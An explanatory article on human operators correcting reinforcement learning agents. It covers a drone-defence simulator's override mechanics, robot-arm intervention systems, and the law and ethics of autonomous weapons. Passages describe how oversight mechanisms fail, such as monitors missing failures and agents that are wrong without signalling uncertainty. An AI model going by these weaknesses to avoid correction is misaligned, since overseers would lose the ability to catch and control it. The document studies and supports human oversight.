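# Human correction of a reinforcement learning agent's policy as a way to keep human authority in high-stakes operations

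## What does it mean to correct an agent's policy?

Policy correction is a way for a person and a machine to share control. A trained agent runs an operation, and a human operator steps in only where its behaviour seems wrong. For example, five drones, each steered by a trained agent, are circling near an airport's restricted zone when an unknown drone approaches with a payload that may be dangerous. The five turn towards it. The operator, watching on a map, suspects that the intruder is about to swing wide, selects one of the five and clicks on an empty patch of sky well off to the side. That drone leaves the chase and flies there, where the agent would not have sent it.

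The scene and the proposal built on it come from Islam, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*. They worked in simulation, in a project of the University of Alberta with the defence and technology group Thales and the Montreal firm AI Redefined. They present correction as a way to "maintain the exercise of authority and direction by humans" in unpredictable operations with high ethical stakes. They also claim that it takes less effort and gives better results than steering every drone by hand.

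### How the agent chooses

The agents in this simulator learned to intercept drones by reinforcement learning, without anyone writing down how to do it. Each agent tried actions, received a score after each attempt, and adjusted its behavior to get higher scores.

The *state* is the information the agent acts on at a given moment. For each drone, it consists of twelve numbers: the distance to the intruder along two axes (if the sensors have found it), the distance to the centre of the restricted zone along the same axes, and these same distances at each of the two preceding time steps. It does not include the positions of the other four drones. The *action* is what the agent does in response to the state, which here is a turn one way or the other. The *reward* is a number the agent receives as feedback. The team gets +1 if any drone neutralises the intruder and −1 if the intruder enters the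 restricted zone. Each drone also gets a small reward at every step in proportion to how much closer it has moved to the intruder. An *episode* is one attack, from the starting positions to the end. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action.

A good turn now may pay off only many steps later, so the agent needs a way to credit early actions with late rewards. Reinforcement learning does this with the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

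G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Islam and colleagues set it to 0.99. If a drone catches the intruder on the third step, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, ignoring the small reward for closing the gap. The return is then 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801. If the intruder reaches the zone on the third step instead, the return is −0.9801. A catch that takes 103 steps has a return of only about 0.36, so a quick interception is worth more than a slow one.

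Nobody knows the return in advance, because the sensors are noisy and the intruder's route varies. The agent therefore uses an estimate called the *action value*, Q(s,a), which is the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In the airport simulator, a neural network produces two action values at every step, one for each turn, and the policy is to take the turn with the larger value. If the network gives 0.62 for a left turn and 0.55 for a right turn, the drone turns left.

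Training changes these estimates. Islam (2024), in a master's thesis with the same title as the study, gives the standard update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the next state, "max" picks out the best action value available there, and α is a learning rate that sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Say the drone turns left, gets no reward, and ends up in a state whose best value is only 0.40. The experience suggests that the left turn was worth 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.396 and not 0.62. With α at 0.1, the estimate drops to about 0.598. After four experiences of this kind it stands at 0.54, which is below the 0.55 for a right turn, and from then on the drone turns right in that situation. That is a change of policy. (In a neural network the update moves shared weights and not a single entry in a table, so the values of similar states shift along with it.)

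### Replacing an action and changing a policy

In this literature, "correction" refers to two different operations. One is the *override*, in which the operator's action immediately replaces the agent's on a particular drone. The other is training the agent on what the operator did, so that the agent acts differently in future.

Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on the same drone problem by an overlapping team, write the override as a switch:

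u = φ u_H + (1 − φ) u_A

Here u is the action the drone carries out, u_H is the human's action, u_A is the agent's action, and φ is either 1 or 0. When the operator takes control of a drone, φ for that drone becomes 1 and the agent's action drops out of the equation. This doesn't change the action values, so if the operator gives back control and the same situation comes up tomorrow, the network will produce 0.62 and 0.55 again, and the drone will turn left again.

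An override still has effects after it ends, because it changes the state of the world even though it leaves the policy unchanged. The agent resumes from wherever the operator left the drone, which may be a place the agent seldom reached in training. The other four agents do not adjust for the detour, because no agent receives the others' positions.

To train an agent on corrections, the system stores the state together with the operator's action, and a learning algorithm later uses the record to adjust the agent's estimates. *Q-OIL* (2026), a paper on learning from human interventions, lists several uses that researchers have found for such records: imitating the human's action directly, converting the correction into a reward, and running ordinary reinforcement learning on the recorded steps. This training doesn't help the operator during the attack in which the correction happens, but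 it later affects the agent's behavior in every situation that the network treats as similar.

Two demonstrations by Arabneydi and colleagues show the difference between overriding agents and advising them during training. In the first, three enemy drones approach five defenders, and the two nearest are decoys meant to draw attention from the third, which is the real threat. The decoys fool the trained agents, but when a human operator overrides the agents during the attack, the defenders stop all three drones. The override rescued that operation without teaching the agents anything. The agents probably failed in large part because of a hand-written rule in this version of the system, which assigned each defender to its closest enemy. In the second demonstration, 50 defenders beat 100 attackers without any override. These agents had received advice in 20 per cent of their training, from a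 heuristic algorithm and an already trained agent that stood in for the human. The researchers show flight paths for these attacks but no success rates, so the demonstrations illustrate the difference but do not measure it.

Many systems do both at once. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained robots on jobs such as plugging in a phone charger, where an error of a few millimetres ruins the attempt. When a person steps in during training, their movement replaces the one the robot would have made. The system stores both movements and uses the difference between them to learn where human corrections are consistent and where they vary. The policy must then stay close to the human corrections where they are consistent, but can improve on them where they vary. Islam and colleagues likewise let people override trained agents, then used the recordings to train new ones.

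The two projects differ in whether a person stays involved after training. Zhao and colleagues use human interventions only to train the robot, and they count it as a success that people intervened less often than with an earlier method (a rate of 30.5 per cent against 49.0). The airport proposal is meant to keep the operator involved while the drones are in use. A policy trained on past corrections may partly reflect what someone wanted at the time, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what the drones do now.

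A "correction" also no longer has to come from a human. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), another learned agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control. Humans can still take over, but only as a safety backup.

The two operations also differ in how much the operator knows about what is being changed. An operator who sends a drone to a point on the map knows the order, can watch the drone carry it out, and can cancel it, but one whose orders become training data does not know what the network will learn from them. If an operator repeatedly sends drones past the two nearest intruders because they are decoys, the network might learn to assign a higher value to flying past decoys, or to flying past near intruders in general, including real ones. However, an operator who only overrides has to catch the same mistake every time it occurs.

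A third term, *off-policy correction*, sounds similar but refers to a statistical adjustment for learning about one policy from data that a different policy produced. Suppose the recorded flights come from an old policy that turned left 80 per cent of the time in some state, while the policy under study turns left 40 per cent of the time. Left turns are then over-represented in the data, and a common remedy, importance sampling, weights each left turn by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each right turn by 0.6/0.2 = 3. This adjustment doesn't require a human or a judgement that any behaviour was wrong. Islam and colleagues mention the technique to distinguish it from their own subject. Both kinds of correction can be used in the same system, because an operator's overrides are also data that the agent's policy did not produce, but a paper with "off-policy correction" in its title will usually not involve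 an operator.

### From full human control to full autonomy

Correcting an agent while it runs is one of several ways to divide work between a human and an agent. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) presents a number of these as short programs that sit between the agent and the world. The program for full autonomy lets through every action the agent chooses. In the program for full human control, the human chooses every action without input from the agent. Another program checks each action the agent proposes and lets through only the acceptable ones. The clearest difference between these arrangements is what happens when the operator does nothing.

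| Arrangement | Who picks the action | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full human control | The operator, for every drone throughout | The drones get no new direction |
| Human approval of each action | The agent proposes, the operator accepts or rejects | The proposed action waits |
| Correction of a running agent | The agent, unless the operator overrides it | The agent's action goes ahead |
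| Full autonomy | The agent | The agent's action goes ahead, as it would in any case |

Approval looks like the most careful way to use an agent. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When it tries to step into a pit, the human blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was, and gives it a penalty at least as bad as the pit. The agent never falls in and becomes less likely to try again. This single intervention combines a block, which replaces the action, with a penalty, which changes the policy.

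Approving every action can take too much work. Abel and colleagues used programs in place of people in their experiments because a real person checking the agent would have had a huge amount to do and could have slowed training unacceptably. In the airport scenario by Arabneydi and colleagues, one attack often lasts a few hundred time steps, and with five drones, two hundred steps would require a thousand approvals. Correction removes that burden by letting actions proceed by default, so the operator must instead notice when one needs correcting.

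The usual labels don't distinguish these arrangements well. Writers on defence often say "human in the loop" for a person who actively takes part in each decision and "human on the loop" for a supervisor who steps in when needed. Reinforcement learning researchers use "human in the loop" for nearly any arrangement, including systems where the human was present only during training. Arabneydi and colleagues use it both for advice during training and for a supervisor who overrides the agents during an attack.

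An operation can also move between rows of the table. The switch φ is set separately for each drone, so an operator can fly one by hand while the agents fly the other four, and can change the division from minute to minute. In the simulator of Islam and colleagues, a drone follows the operator's points on the map until it has reached them all, then returns to its agent's control. The same software can therefore run the airport under effectively full human control, if the operator keeps adding points for all five drones, or under full autonomy, if the operator never intervenes.

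## Why is correction proposed for unpredictable and ethically serious operations?

The same software can run the airport anywhere between full human control and full autonomy, so a designer needs a reason to settle in between. Islam and colleagues give one, in pieces spread over their introduction. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation that the operation will bring.
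2. In some of those situations a person will have relevant information that the agents lack.
3. Some of the choices call for moral judgement, which people exercise better than agents.
4. One person cannot steer many fast machines at once.
5. So the agents should act, and a person should watch them and override them where they go wrong.

The claims about foresight, information and steering are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. The claim about moral judgement is partly empirical and partly moral. The conclusion depends on that moral part because it is about what people should do, which can't follow from empirical claims alone.

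### Unforeseen situations and missing context

Islam and colleagues describe defence operations as often highly unpredictable, and they think people can only partly anticipate the scenarios that arise in safety-critical work. This matters more for trained agents than for older automation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants the US Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, compared the two in a 2026 policy paper. Long-serving defensive weapons, such as the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot missile system, run on rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can trace afterwards why an input led to an output. A trained network has no such hand-written rules, and its accuracy can drop sharply, with no warning to the operator, on inputs unlike its training data. For example, the group says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would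 do badly on images of Russia or Germany.

Defence also involves an opponent who looks for such gaps. The attackers in the airport simulator plan with knowledge of the defenders' strategy. Real attackers who did the same would choose the situations that the agents handle worst, so a low error rate in testing would not reliably predict the error rate in an attack.

None of this yet favours a human, because a situation that nobody foresaw is new to the operator too. Islam and colleagues give an example where a human could do better. At night, an airport authority system detects rapid movement and classifies it as an intruder, when it is the local police on a routine patrol of the perimeter. An operator who knows about the patrols would recognise this and hold the drones back. An agent might not, because each agent in the simulator acts only on twelve distances, and no combination of distances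 identifies a police drone, so more training on those inputs would not teach it to spare one.

The operator's advantage in this case is a piece of information, and designers can often supply information. If the police sent their flight plans to the system, and the agent received one more number that marked a drone as friendly or unknown, it could learn to leave patrols alone. The operator would still have the advantage of knowing context that no designer thought to supply. This claim is narrower than "people understand context and agents don't", but it is easier to defend because longer training on the same inputs would not make it false. The simulator doesn't test it, because the approaching drone is always an enemy and the team earns its reward by neutralising it, so an operator never has reason to call the defenders off.

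### Moral judgement

Islam and colleagues write that people make better decisions than agents because people draw on moral values as well as context. This mixes the claim that people decide better with the claim that they should be the ones to decide.

Suppose the drones can bring the intruder down now, over a car park with a few people in it, or wait for open ground and risk it reaching the terminal. A researcher could test whether operators choose better than agents in cases like this by giving both a hundred of them and having a panel rate the answers without knowing whose they were. The operators might do worse, since they also make errors of judgement, and the result might change as agents improve.

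Someone could also argue that a person should make the choice even if the agent would choose equally well, for example because someone should be accountable for it to the people in the car park. This is a moral claim, so scores on the hundred cases are not evidence for or against it.

The proposal depends on the moral claim because its stated purpose is to keep authority with humans. If operators were there only because they choose better than agents, there would be no reason to keep them once agents chose better, and each override would then be more likely to do harm than good.

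### Too many machines for one person

One operator cannot make every turn for a large fleet. Islam and colleagues cite research in which overseeing several agents increased a person's monitoring load and could hurt performance, and they argue that more capable agents would relieve the operator. But correction also requires the operator to watch several agents at once, so the research counts against it too, though perhaps less than against steering by hand. Their own user study compared the workload of correction with that of steering by hand.

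The difficulty of steering also doesn't rule out every stricter arrangement. Approving every turn during an intruder's attack might take a thousand decisions, but neutralising the intruder takes only one. The agents could do all the flying and wait for a person's consent before neutralising it. The American company Anduril reportedly runs its Altius drones this way. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts that the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Anduril has marketed it with an operator who merely supervises. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort.

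Even this might be too much for one person if there are a hundred attackers. When there is only one, anyone who prefers correction to approval has to explain why the drones should not wait for approval, and the usual explanation is that there is no time.

### The same argument for a power grid

The argument for human correction also applies outside weapons. For example, a trained agent might switch lines and generators to keep a power grid in balance. A storm brings down two lines in a combination the agent never met in training, and it starts to cut supply to the district where a cut lowers its score least. The operator has just heard by telephone that the hospital there is on its last backup generator, and cuts a different district instead. The operator needs to be able to correct the agent because it had no input for the telephone call and because choosing who loses power is a moral decision.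 The agent is still needed because a grid has far more switches than one person can work by hand in a storm.

Engineers in civil industries accepted parts of this reasoning some time ago. Industry standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation, or else for a fail-safe, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out in a paper for the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2019). The ICRC, which works to protect people in war and uphold the law of armed conflict, had gathered independent experts in robotics and AI in June 2018 to see what this civilian experience could teach about weapons. It published the results in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*.

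An industrial robot can usually stop mid-movement without hurting anyone, but stopping the grid agent can be dangerous. If the operator switches it off during the storm, the control room must take over all the switching at once. Switching off five defending drones at the airport would likewise give the intruder a clear path. An operator who can only stop such a system must either accept what the agent is doing or abandon the operation, and in an emergency most people would probably accept it. Correction lets the operator change one action while the rest of the operation continues. This may be the best reason to prefer it to a stop button, and it applies wherever stopping is dangerous.

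### Rival views on the use of force

Correction keeps a person involved in a decision to use force without requiring that person to make it. People disagree about whether this is too little human involvement or too much.

The ICRC is among the former. Its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An armed fleet under correction meets that definition, and so stays in the disputed category despite the override, because the agents go ahead if the operator does nothing.

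The ICRC's 2019 paper raises the practical concern that the user of such a weapon is uncertain of the specific target and the timing of the attack. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that people lose agency in decisions to use force, moral responsibility becomes diffuse, and the people attacked lose their dignity. It considers these ethical concerns most serious when the targets are people, but they also apply to weapons aimed at objects if destroying the object endangers life. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council on the subject on 24 November 2026, and the ICRC (2026) published her statement under the headline that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

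In March the ICRC (2026) proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would also ban unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. All other autonomous weapons would be legal without a human decision before every shot, but the treaty would limit their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and the situations in which they are used. They would also need "effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation".

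The airport fleet would fare badly under these terms. It attacks drones and not people, so it would escape the ban on anti-personnel weapons. But a neural network that may fail without warning in an unfamiliar situation could well count as unpredictable. Islam and colleagues offer human correction as the remedy for exactly such failures, while the ICRC would prohibit the weapon if they are bad enough. The limits on situations would also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects, and a working passenger airport is full of both. An operator with an excellent override would not change that. (The ICRC's proposal concerns armed conflict. Police defending an airport in peacetime would be under different law.)

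Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants new international law "to ensure human control over force" and a treaty banning killer robots. On the website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* (2026), the coalition bases its moral case on "digital dehumanisation", the idea that technology reduces human value, and concludes that human control must stay central.

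*Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a site for military professionals, disputes the claim that one person cannot keep up with many fast machines. It argues that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. On this view, if five drones are too fast for one operator, the military should slow them down, and it could also use fewer drones or hire more operators. The article also argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. That would apply to a policy trained on past corrections, because the human input ended before the attack began.

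People who worry that human involvement is too great a handicap point to the same speeds. In a 2016 study, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board listed among the benefits of autonomy better and faster decisions in time-critical operations, fewer soldiers in danger, and missions that would otherwise be impossible. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which quotes the study, considers the loss of communications the strongest case for autonomy. If an enemy jams the radio link, a machine that depends on an operator's approval stops working. Just Security gives the current example of the Russian V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without radio control.

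Correction works better than approval here because the agents do not have to wait for a person. But if the link fails, a fleet that relies on correction becomes fully autonomous unless its designers have programmed it to withdraw. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues more broadly that the speed and isolation that make autonomy useful are also the conditions in which errors are most dangerous and people are least able to catch them. It proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. An attacker flying at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time, which is presumably why the proposal lets commanders waive the rule and excludes time-critical defensive systems. Airport defence is close to the standard example of such a system, so the rule would probably not apply there.

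The disagreement between supporters of correction and supporters of stricter methods is therefore about whether an operator who does not intervene has exercised authority. Supporters of correction would say that an operator who watches the drones close in and does nothing has done so. A critic would reply that the operator may have been looking at another drone and so may not have chosen to let these ones continue.

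### What US policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Just Security notes that the standard does not require constant control by an operator. A commander might satisfy it by judging carefully when and where to switch a weapon on. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the 2012 wording instead of clarifying it.

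The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon by what the operator does:

| Kind of weapon | Operator's part |
| --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs |
| Autonomous, without such supervision | None required after activation |

A fleet under correction belongs in the middle row, but the directive does not require the military to choose that row. It permits weapons that no one supervises after activation if senior officials approve them before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. Every weapon must have an interface with clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Operators must therefore be able to switch functions off, but the directive does not require that they be able to send one drone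 somewhere else.

Supervision does bring an administrative advantage. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they attack objects rather than people and protect an installation with personnel against time-critical or saturation attacks. If the airport fleet were stationed at an American air base, it would match this wording almost exactly. It would still need testing, legal review and a usable interface, but not the two rounds of high-level approval. Developers therefore have a reason to include an override even if operators could not use it well.

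The American directive requires more for changing an agent's policy after a mistake than for overruling the agent during one. Testers of any weapon with AI must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. For weapons that go through senior review, officials must also verify before deployment that reprogramming is quick enough to correct unintended behaviour in time.

This may change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that orders the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. According to Just Security, the Pentagon has 90 days, which puts the deadline in early September. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Weapons would have to allow for supervision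 and include methods for intervention or termination, as well as fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the military would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets.

Requiring manual control would bring American law much closer to requiring a power to correct, since an operator who can fly a drone by hand can replace its actions. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its only outright ban is on using them for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

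### The European Union and the United Nations

European law comes closest to requiring correction, but not for weapons. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act therefore treats overriding and stopping as separate powers, which matters when a halt is dangerous. AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply counts as high-risk, so the operator who spares the hospital would be using a power of the kind that Article 14 requires.

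The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027 for uses such as power supply and August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 therefore would not prohibit a European army from defending an air base with agents that nobody can override.

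International law has no specific rule on autonomous weapons yet. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties whose protocols include a ban on blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer circulated a draft mandate for treaty negotiations. It proposed fifteen negotiating days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw broad political support for controls. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. But the convention works by consensus, so a large majority is not enough.

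On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the conference agreed only to start developing international rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed the outcome to American and Russian opposition, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, observed that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure and repeated its call for binding rules. Because governments have yet to write the rules, the decision does not require a power to correct or any other human role.

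## How does an operator take over from an agent and hand control back?

When engineers build the system, they decide what an operator can change during an override, how quickly, and what the agent does afterwards. The airport simulator has one of the simpler override mechanisms.

### Taking over a drone at the airport

Islam and colleagues built the simulator on Cogment, an open-source platform that carries observations to agents and people and carries their commands back. Cogment gives each defending drone two possible controllers, the trained agent and a program that carries out the operator's orders. The operator's program ranks higher, so any change of speed or direction it commands replaces the agent's choice. When it commands nothing, the agent flies the drone.

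A takeover goes like this:

1. The operator right-clicks on a drone to select it, then left-clicks on the map where it should go. The click creates a waypoint, which appears as a grey circle.
2. Cogment gives the operator's program control of that drone, and the program flies it to the waypoint by the shortest path that its speed and turning allow. The agents keep flying the other four.
3. The operator can add as many waypoints as they like, or delete one if the intruder does something unexpected.
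4. Once no waypoints remain, either because the drone has reached them or because the operator has deleted them, the agent resumes control.

The operator therefore chooses destinations and leaves the steering to software, which makes it practical to redirect several drones in one attack. But each waypoint is fixed, so if the intruder turns the other way, the drone keeps flying to the old waypoint until the operator intervenes again.

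Control also returns to the agent automatically when the drone reaches its last waypoint, whether or not anyone is watching. The agent could then send the drone straight back to the decoy that the operator had pulled it away from. An operator who wants a drone to stay in an area has to keep adding waypoints.

The platform also accepts orders at two higher levels. A person or an agent can assign a target to a drone, and above that, a commander can mark an area of interest. For example, an order to cover the northern approach might move three drones at once but would leave the agents to decide which drone goes where and how it gets there.

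### The time available

The intruder starts about 1,000 metres from the restricted zone and flies at up to 10 metres a second, so on a straight path at full speed it arrives after about 100 seconds. A detour gives the defenders longer. The exact time also varies because the simulator picks the starting point at random within a circle.

The operator can't spend all 100 seconds deciding, because a drone needs time to reach the intruder. Suppose the operator wants a drone to meet the intruder 400 metres from the zone, which the intruder reaches after 60 seconds. If the nearest free drone is 300 metres from that point, the flight takes 30 seconds at full speed, so the operator has to notice the problem, choose a drone and place the waypoint within the first 30 seconds. A late order may be useless, because the defenders have the same top speed as the intruder and a drone that ends up behind it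 can't catch it on a straight run.

The drone must also get within 10 metres of the intruder to neutralise it. The ground radar scans for the intruder once a second and misses it 5 per cent of the time. The intruder can move 10 metres in one second, so its radar position on the map can be off by the drone's entire neutralising range. A waypoint is probably accurate enough to send a drone to the right part of the sky, but the agent is better suited to the last stretch because it can choose a new turn at every time step.

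Participants in the study did not have to meet this deadline, because they could pause the simulation for as long as they liked. They could also run it at normal speed, twice normal speed or five times normal speed, and at the fastest setting the 100 seconds pass in 20. Communication in the simulator is perfect and instant, whereas a two-second delay on a real radio link would come out of the operator's 30 seconds. The takeover mechanism works in software, but the study doesn't show that a person could use it in time against a real intruder, which also depends on how quickly people notice that something is wrong.

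### Replacing, nudging and previewing

Some robot arms allow full takeover, as the airport system does. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the operator of a robot that handles objects with dexterous hands can replace its action with a remote-controlled one at any time. In *I3L* (2026), the human's command takes over as soon as the operator touches the controls of a real robot arm. *I3L* also describes a gradual takeover, in which the commands shift steadily from the policy's to the human's over two seconds. This avoids jerking the arm, but an airport drone would travel 20 metres before the operator had full control.

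A lighter form of correction leaves the agent in charge and adjusts what it does. Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCorrect*, let a person nudge a robot arm with a virtual-reality controller. While the person holds down a button, the system measures how far the controller has moved from where it was when they pressed it. It scales and smooths that movement, limits how fast it can change, and adds it to the robot's own action:

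corrected action = agent's action + operator's offset

The system updates the offset about fifteen times a second, while the policy replans only about once a second, so the robot responds to the nudge without waiting for the next plan. After the person releases the button, the offset fades and the robot returns smoothly to the policy's course.

Welte and colleagues designed these nudges for near misses, such as a gripper that closes just to one side of a cube. They argue that showing the robot which way to move takes less effort than specifying exactly where it should be. On sixteen starting conditions that the original policy handled badly, training on the nudges raised the robot's successes from 4 in 160 trials to 134. This is good evidence that nudges contain useful information, but the experiments did not measure workload, so they don't show that nudges are easier for the operator.

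A nudge gives the operator less control than a full takeover because the result still depends on the agent. If a drone's agent commands a turn of 20 degrees to the left and the operator adds 5 degrees to the right, the drone turns 15 degrees left. If the agent then decides on 40 degrees left, the same nudge produces 35. The operator has changed the drone's course without ever deciding what it is. This is fine when the two agree on the aim and differ on the details, but an operator who thinks the drone is chasing the wrong intruder needs to replace the command. (The airport agents could not accept small nudges anyway, since each chooses only between two turns.)

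*Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers both forms in one system for two-armed robots with dexterous hands. Its settings include weights for human authority. In full takeover the human's input dominates, while in "copilot" mode the policy stays primary and the human adds local corrections. Using these weights is like letting the override switch φ take values between 0 and 1. Designers have to be careful about how they combine the commands. If a drone's agent commands a 20-degree left turn to avoid an obstacle and the operator commands a 20-degree right turn, a simple average sends the drone straight into it.

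Another approach is to show the operator what the agent is about to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, built a system called PHIL, which uses a headset to show the operator the robot's planned movement in the real workspace. Each plan has 30 steps and the robot carries out 20 steps a second, so the operator sees 1.5 seconds ahead. The system makes a new plan every half second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and moves the arm by hand. For example, one robot that was supposed to put a carrot in a pot planned to move towards the pot before picking up the carrot, and the operator took over before it did.

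PHIL also helps the operator decide when to hand control back. During a takeover, the policy keeps planning from the robot's current position, and the headset shows each new plan without the robot carrying it out. When the latest plan looks acceptable, the operator releases the trigger and control returns to the policy at once. The airport operator has to decide without this preview, because the map doesn't show where the agent will turn after the last waypoint.

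The evidence for previewing is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained robots on five episodes of corrections. Those trained with PHIL succeeded in 70.3 per cent of trials on average, against 44.0 per cent for an established method without previews, but the two methods also learned from the corrections in different ways. When the researchers added only the preview to the established method, success stayed the same on one task, fell from 48 to 40 per cent on another, and rose on the other two, in one case by a single trial out of 25. With PHIL's way of learning, the preview helped on all four tasks. The preview had a clearer effect on wasted movement. In 120 successful runs with each kind of data, robots trained on ordinary corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, and those trained on previewed corrections made 21. The researchers didn't count how many errors the operators prevented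 while watching, which would matter most for an operation in progress.

A preview of 1.5 seconds would cover only 15 metres of an airport drone's flight. A designer could extend it by simulating further ahead, but the forecast would then depend on a guess about the intruder's route, and that route may be what the operator and the agent disagree about.

### Who starts a takeover

In all of these systems, the operator decides when to step in. This gives the operator the most control, because they can intervene for any reason, including one the designers never thought of. But someone has to watch the agent the whole time. Several research groups have tried to remove that burden by letting software decide when a human is needed.

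Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, had a robot stop and request help. The robot pushes a cube along a shelf in five phases: it approaches, lines up, pushes, withdraws and returns home. Its network has a specialised part for each phase and gives each part a weight, with the five weights adding up to 1. The researchers measure how spread out the weights are with a quantity called entropy:

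H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the weights. H is 0 when one part has all the weight and 1 when all five have equal weight. A high value suggests that the network has not settled on an action.

H alone doesn't distinguish a normal change of phase from a fault. If two parts have weights of 0.475 each and the other three share the rest, H is about 0.57, which is above the thresholds for requesting help (0.50 in one task and 0.46 in the other). The robot is probably moving from one phase to the next if those two parts are for approaching and lining up, but with the same H, something has gone wrong if they are for approaching and returning home. Heo and colleagues therefore also use the order of the phases. Their rule ignores high entropy for up to 1.5 seconds while the weight shifts to the next phase. It requests help if high entropy persists outside such a shift,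 if the shift takes too long, or if the weight keeps going back to an earlier phase. The robot then holds still until a person takes control.

To check the timing of the requests, the researchers replayed the rule on 100 recorded runs without human intervention, 65 of which had ended in failure. With its normal settings, the rule made a request at a suitable moment in 46 of the 65 failed runs. In the other 19, it made no request or made its first one at the wrong time. The rule did worst when the robot touched the cube but didn't push it far enough. An operator who relied on these requests would have missed more than a quarter of the failures, and even a well-timed request doesn't guarantee that the operator could have rescued the run.

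The rule did better as a way to collect training data. Robots trained on corrections prompted by the rule completed the two tasks in 84 and 78 per cent of trials, compared with 72 and 68 per cent for robots trained on about the same amount of correction with a human choosing when to step in. The gap could be partly chance, because each figure comes from 50 trials and only one set of corrections. The comparison is also about which corrections teach a robot most, and these may not be the ones that matter most to the operator.

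The airport drones cannot hold still because the simulator models them on fixed-wing aircraft. The agent would have to keep flying while it waited for an answer, and the designer would have to decide what it should do in the meantime.

A more basic limitation is that an agent can be wrong without being uncertain. An airport agent could mistake the police patrol for an intruder with full confidence and never request help. If requests are the only way to start a takeover, the operator gets to judge only the mistakes for which the agent requests help. Adding requests to an override that the operator can use at any time takes nothing away from the operator and may provide a useful warning, as long as people don't start to treat the absence of a request as a sign that all is well.

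Software can also switch control in both directions. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), a monitor gives control to the operator when the robot seems to be failing and returns it when the robot seems able to continue. With a single threshold, a slight rise in the warning score could send control back to the operator moments after the policy resumed. *AutoIntervene* avoids this by using separate criteria for the two directions, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The monitor's performance depends on its design. When the researchers stopped the monitor from updating part of the information it compares the robot's behaviour with, it made only 30 per cent of the necessary switches to the operator, and the robot could keep repeating a failed grasp. With a system like this, operators also no longer decide when to hand back control, even though they may still have a reason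 to keep it.

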